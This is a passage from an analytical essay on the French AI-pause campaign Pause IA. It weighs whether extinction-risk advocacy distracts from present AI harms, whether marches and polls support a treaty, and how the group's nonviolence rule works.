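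### Do they draw attention away from other harms?

This charge became prominent in 2023, when the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. A reply, *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Le Mouton numérique, the anti-capitalist collective, makes a version of this case that draws on its campaign against the algorithm that France's family benefits agency, the CAF, uses to choose which claimants to investigate. Its members told Gresea that this work made the dangers of AI much more tangible than the distant dystopias of science fiction. But they also criticised themselves, saying that the press wrote a great deal about the algorithm and rarely interviewed people who had lost their income for long periods during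 an investigation. They fear that if their legal action gets rid of the algorithm, everyone will lose interest, and human officials will carry out just as many unfair checks.

On this account, a campaign about a present-day algorithm can distract people too, as warnings of extinction can, by turning a dispute about how the state treats poor people into one about software. The collective is criticizing technology campaigns in general, including its own, so Pause IA would have to answer the criticism even if it never mentioned extinction.

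Gresea asked Fournes whether the focus on extinction diverted attention from invisible labour, data annotation, environmental harm and surveillance capitalism. He replied that too few people were aware of AI's risks at all, and that regulators who focus on current risks will always be late. His examples were deepfakes and cybersecurity. He did not mention annotators, the environment or surveillance in that answer.

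Earlier in the interview, he had argued that people who become aware of extinction risks also become aware of "the other type of risks", and vice versa. But he was comparing existential risks with catastrophic ones, so someone could accept his argument and still think that badly paid annotators get forgotten.

#### What the experiments measured

The best direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. Respondents worried much more about immediate harms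 than about existential risks. Reading the catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightened readers stop caring about present problems. It doesn't support the claim that fear of extinction makes people care more about everything else, since concern about immediate harms only held steady. The treatment was also brief, and a survey lets people express high concern about everything, whereas a newspaper has one front page, a parliament has limited time, and a foundation can't give the same money to two groups.

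Commentators have sometimes missed this difference. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as disproving the distraction claim. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

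There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several ways talk of extinction might distract from present harms, including by leading politicians to write laws about future AI, and finds the claims that it does so largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms hadn't fallen, and in some cases had grown alongside discussion of extinction. This suggests the two don't simply compete for attention, but attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

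The public doesn't seem to want to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared the views of 120 AI experts and 400 American voters on 18 risks, ranging from discrimination to existential threats. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more serious than the experts did, and the paper recommended balancing policy across all of them.

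#### Late rules

European law offers a partial test of both the distraction charge and Fournes's reply about delay. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most powerful, began to apply in August 2025. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, address many present harms and were due to start a year later. But in 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules for powerful models stayed in place.

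The delay probably happened because technical standards were late and businesses complained about the burden, though at first sight it is what the distraction charge predicts. The officials and companies who wanted the delay were mostly worried about competitiveness. Fournes wants the Act properly applied, and told Gresea that if the EU couldn't manage such a moderate law, it had no chance of achieving anything stronger.

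The postponement strongly supports his claim that regulation is slow. He estimated six months for analysis and one to two years for regulation, and concluded that regulators were dealing with the risks of three years ago. The last of the postponed duties will take effect more than seven years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026. DeepNude, an early app of this kind, appeared in 2019.

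But delay is a reason to write rules in advance, and legislators could do that for job losses or emotional dependence on chatbots as well as for extinction. The argument is also awkward for someone whose main demand is an international treaty, which could easily take longer than a European law.

### What Pause IA says about other harms

Fournes tries to avoid choosing between extinction risk and present harms by presenting his group as pro-technology and concerned about many kinds of harm. In March 2024, the French government's AI Commission, led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, published its recommendations. *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, apparently written by Pause IA that year, takes this broader approach in reply. Its English draft accuses the commission of ignoring AI safety researchers and mocking existential risk, but also of drawing a positive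 conclusion about jobs after citing a study that pointed the other way, dismissing cybersecurity in two sentences, and asserting without sources that AI doesn't threaten originality in art.

The draft listed existential risk first among its examples. The final French version moved jobs and cybersecurity to the front and added recommendation algorithms, which suggests someone thought these would persuade French readers more easily. The draft's summary also included a complaint that industry representatives dominated the commission, of which Mensch was a member.

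The list partly answers the charge of distraction, but it leaves out most of what Gresea asked about. Data annotators, surveillance and the environmental impact of data centres aren't among the draft's main criticisms. Halting the largest training runs would remove one source of demand for electricity, but people would go on using existing models, which also need data centres.

Fournes's support for specialised AI puts him in sharper conflict with Le Mouton numérique. The collective opposes the CAF's scoring algorithm and automated video surveillance, but both are specialised systems, so his pause would leave them running. He does want scoring systems to be public and auditable. The collective would probably answer that a transparent algorithm can still send investigators after the poorest claimants, and that the first question is whether anyone needs the system. Calling Pause IA pro-technology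 may reassure an engineer or a minister, but it won't reassure critics who want less digital technology.

Campaigners may also have a tactical reason to talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. They find that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Devillers, like Fournes, cites the suicides of young chatbot users, but she proposes stricter rules for chatbots. A campaigner could cite those deaths to argue for both the rules and a pause.

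## Do marches and public campaigning work?

Even if Fournes is right about the danger and a treaty is feasible, marching through Paris might be a poor way to get one. His group, Pause IA, partly concedes this. It wrote that some demonstrations produce no tangible result, but that in other cases protesters get what they ask for, probably because of their actions. It also pointed out that it talks directly to governments as well as demonstrating.

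### How a march could lead to a treaty

Fournes's theory of change, his account of how the campaign's actions will bring about the result it wants, begins with the public because he thinks too few people know about the risks. Campaigners inform the public, then train the most willing to write to and meet their representatives. Politicians who have heard from worried voters and been briefed by the campaign can then back a treaty without fearing for their seats.

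Public campaigning relies on politicians caring about votes, which Pause IA takes as given. It adds that politicians may judge the risks more clearly than company executives because they have no profits at stake. Marches attract press coverage and recruits, and can put pressure on companies. The group prefers laws to voluntary restraint, but it defends protests outside AI laboratories because a company's reputation affects its customers and staff.

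If no pause comes soon, Pause IA also expects mass unemployment or some serious incident to win over the majority, and it wants to be ready to guide politicians when that happens. It therefore warns supporters not to judge the campaign by short-term results. That is sensible advice, but it makes the theory hard to test, because Pause IA can always explain a lack of results by saying that such an event hasn't happened yet.

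### What the critics say

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that a protest works largely as a signal of what the protesters could do next, such as swing an election or disrupt a business. She was writing about mass movements that gathered crowds online before building much organisation, not about AI. But her argument weakens the case for protests by a small campaign, since a minister can see from a low turnout how few votes are at stake.

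Many people in AI safety have preferred to advise governments and laboratories quietly. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US disagreed in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023), arguing that outside pressure makes the insiders' work easier. Dario Amodei, by contrast, complained in his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action. He thought this had made a backlash inevitable. He didn't name PauseAI, and he runs Anthropic, one of the companies it protests against, but someone with no stake in the company could have the same worry.

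Peaceful protest doesn't seem to prevent campaigners from meeting officials in Brussels or Paris. PauseAI (2026) planned a conference inside the European Parliament for 23 February 2026 and a demonstration outside it the same afternoon. Fournes also told Gresea that he counts on being received at the French Senate and talking to members of the European Parliament. Protest may well reduce campaigners' access to OpenAI, but Fournes's plan depends much less on being welcome there.

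Le Mouton numérique told Gresea that rejecting AI in the abstract can bring people together locally, for instance to block a data centre, but gives them little to act on in practice. It was criticising blanket opposition to AI, which Fournes also rejects, and it didn't mention Pause IA. Still, his campaign has a similar difficulty, because people in France who can object to a nearby data centre have no vote on OpenAI's next training run.

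Fournes says that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough, which makes this problem worse for his case. If so, French voters can at best elect people who will lobby those two governments. France has some influence through its vote in the EU and its ability to host summits, but a French campaign has the least control over the last step in his theory of change.

### The march from one embassy to the other

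Pause IA tried to get around that problem by taking its demand for a treaty to the two countries' embassies. With Stop The AI Race, a campaign founded by Michaël Trazzi, it called a march for Saturday 14 November 2026, four days before Trump was due in China for the summit where he would meet Xi. The appeal in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant told marchers to gather near the American embassy at 11 a.m. and walk along the Seine. They would stop near the Chinese embassy at noon and finish at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The organisers announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day.

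The appeal said a large turnout was very important, but no figure for Paris seems to have been published. Boero wrote about the march for the technology site Clubic eight days beforehand. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) reports that about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to call for a treaty banning superintelligence. One of them, a former software engineer, said a treaty was needed because China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down, which is the same argument the critics make.

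This was very unlikely to affect the summit, and there is no sign that it did. Trump rejected global regulation of AI there five days later.

Turnout at other protests against the AI race gives an idea of the movement's size. Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that hundreds of people marched between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July. Torrez (2026) found only about two dozen protesters on a Thursday morning in September, in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Turnout in London looks more promising for the campaigners. *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest* reports that a few hundred people joined a February march by PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug. By 21 November, a march there for an AI pause had drawn about 1,000 people, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para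 exigir una pausa a la IA*.

PauseAI's British branch can also document a result in London, but Pause IA doesn't appear to have a comparable one. In the summer of 2025, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's office, accusing Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety information it had promised. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed the group's open letter making the same complaint. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The politicians were only asking a company to keep a promise, which is much easier to support than a treaty to halt the AI race.

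### What researchers have measured

It is hard to tell what a protest achieves, because large protests happen where people already support the cause. Andreas Madestam and colleagues addressed this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), a study of the American Tea Party, which campaigned against taxes and government spending. The movement held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away from some of them, so the researchers compared rainy and dry counties that had been equally likely to get rain that day. Any later political difference between the two groups probably came from the size of the rallies.

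The dry counties later had stronger local Tea Party organisations and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester brought the Republicans roughly 7 to 14 more votes. This supports several parts of Fournes's theory, because the rallies recruited activists, changed votes and influenced politicians already in office.

The Tea Party rallies were much larger than the London march. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended them, equivalent to roughly 100,000 to 180,000 people on one day for France's population. If London's 1,000 marchers had the same effect per person, they would bring in 7,000 to 14,000 votes, or about 11 to 22 in each British constituency. The Tea Party could also work through one of two major parties, whereas voters in France and Britain who want a pause have no large party campaigning for one.

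In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of the American civil rights movement, Omar Wasow found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Using rainfall again, he estimated that violent protests in 1968 shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's election. The nonviolent protests did most to change press coverage and opinion when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, which is unlikely to happen on a two-hour walk along the Seine.

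#### Do militant groups help moderate ones?

Some opponents of AI go further than Pause IA. In August 2026, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Such groups, which researchers call a radical flank, could make the whole cause look unreasonable or make its moderate members look reasonable by comparison.

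Brent Simpson and colleagues tested whether radical groups affect support for moderate ones in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, 2,772 participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group, in some cases alongside a more radical one. The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only had radical demands. In a survey conducted around Just Stop Oil's blockade of a London motorway in 2022, support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, also rose, from about 50% to 53%.

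These findings and Wasow's can both be true, since a moderate group may gain supporters while the cause it shares with the militants loses an election. The experiments also made the groups easy to tell apart, which they are not in the AI movement. Someone who hears that Stop AI has blockaded an office may not know that it is separate from Stop The AI Race, PauseAI, PauseAI US and Pause IA.

### Do voters want a pause?

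Pause IA says that nearly 70% of the public supports a pause in AI development and more than 60% supports a treaty banning AGI, but it names no survey for either figure. The first figure is close to the result of an April 2023 YouGov poll, in which 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans about a pause at around the same time and estimated support at 51%. Differences in question wording can easily produce a gap that large.

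A more recent French poll found less support than the 70% Pause IA claims. *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel* (Levy, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,094 French adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September 2026, but doesn't name the pollster or give the exact questions. In the survey, 48.3% wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models and 33.4% wanted it to continue. Even among those who chose one of these answers, only 59% supported suspension. Sampling error on the main figure is about two points, so chance can't explain the difference from 70%.

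The 62.3% who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity are made up of 26.6% who called the risk moderate, 23.5% who called it high and 12.2% who thought the outcome almost certain. More people saw at least a moderate risk than wanted a suspension, so warning people about extinction may not be enough to persuade them to support a pause.

People were much more evenly divided on competitiveness. 42.6% would accept falling behind in return for safer and more responsible AI and 40.2% would not, which is a tie given the sample size. An opponent would put this choice to voters, and a politician might reasonably doubt that the 48.3% would keep their view. Fournes could answer that a treaty wouldn't make France fall behind, but he would first have to convince voters that other countries would sign and keep it.

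The poll does support Pause IA's claim that opinion doesn't follow party lines. Suspension appealed to 55.8% of voters for the left-wing New Popular Front, 50.6% for Macron's Ensemble and 48.4% for the far-right National Rally. Politicians from any of these parties could back the idea without offending most of their own voters. But the theory of change depends on whether people would change their vote over it, which the poll didn't measure.

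Politicians can also hear about the risks without a march. Levy notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed a slowdown in her annual speech that September. Campaigners may have helped to make the idea respectable, but insiders with better access, including Amodei and many laboratory employees, were also asking for a slowdown.

### The rule against violence

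Fournes told Gresea that PauseAI counts damage to property as violence, doesn't tolerate it, and immediately bans anyone in its community who jokes about destroying a data centre. His ethical reason was that change should come through democratic persuasion, not coercion, and his practical reason was that parliaments and serious journalists won't listen to a group with any link to sabotage. He added that destroying a data centre would solve nothing, because copies of the models and the knowledge behind them exist all over the world.

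Data centres are a sensitive subject because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers Fournes credits with developing the case for extinction risk, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant governments enforcing a treaty, not activists. But the philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of Yudkowsky's circle, has warned that people who believe AI is about to kill everyone may decide that violence is justified. The objection is to the message itself, however politely a group delivers it. According to Skai.gr, Trazzi told the crowd in San Francisco in November 2026 that companies might soon build an AI intelligent enough to kill each person there.

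Two incidents give this worry some basis. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone who had been involved with Stop AI, a group that said it was committed to nonviolence. *« On vit dans une dystopie »* (Maari, 2026) reports that activists vandalised the Montreal offices of Mila, a Quebec AI institute, in September 2026, the night before a protest at a nearby industry summit. Yoshua Bengio, one of the campaign's best scientific allies, founded Mila and coordinated the safety report that Fournes recommends.

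Wasow's results suggest that the rule is good strategy as well as good ethics. It can keep violent people out of PauseAI's meetings and show journalists that the group opposes violence, but it can't control someone who hears the same warnings elsewhere or who leaves because they find the group too moderate.

### Can belief make a pause possible?

Much of Fournes's public message attacks the idea that nobody can stop AI. Pause IA calls that idea a self-fulfilling prophecy and argues that high stakes justify trying even when success is unlikely. Other French activists say something similar for different ends. The environmental movement Les Soulèvements de la Terre invited Parisians to an evening of resistance to the "so-called inevitable" wave of AI, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l’IA-bsurde*. The movement wanted them to fight individual projects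 it considers destructive, which doesn't require agreement from the United States or China.

Fatalism probably keeps some people at home, but optimism can too. *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong. The day before the march, the researchers told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they expected became less likely to attend, perhaps because they felt the march could do without them. A campaign that says it is winning may therefore lose marchers, and might do better to tell people that a pause is possible but that their presence matters.

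Trust between governments matters most when both already fear the technology. In the earlier two-country example, trusting the other side was enough to make a pause the better choice at a 20% risk of catastrophe, but not at 5%. If the US and Chinese governments put the risk as low as 5%, Fournes would have to convince them that the danger is greater, as well as that AI can be stopped.
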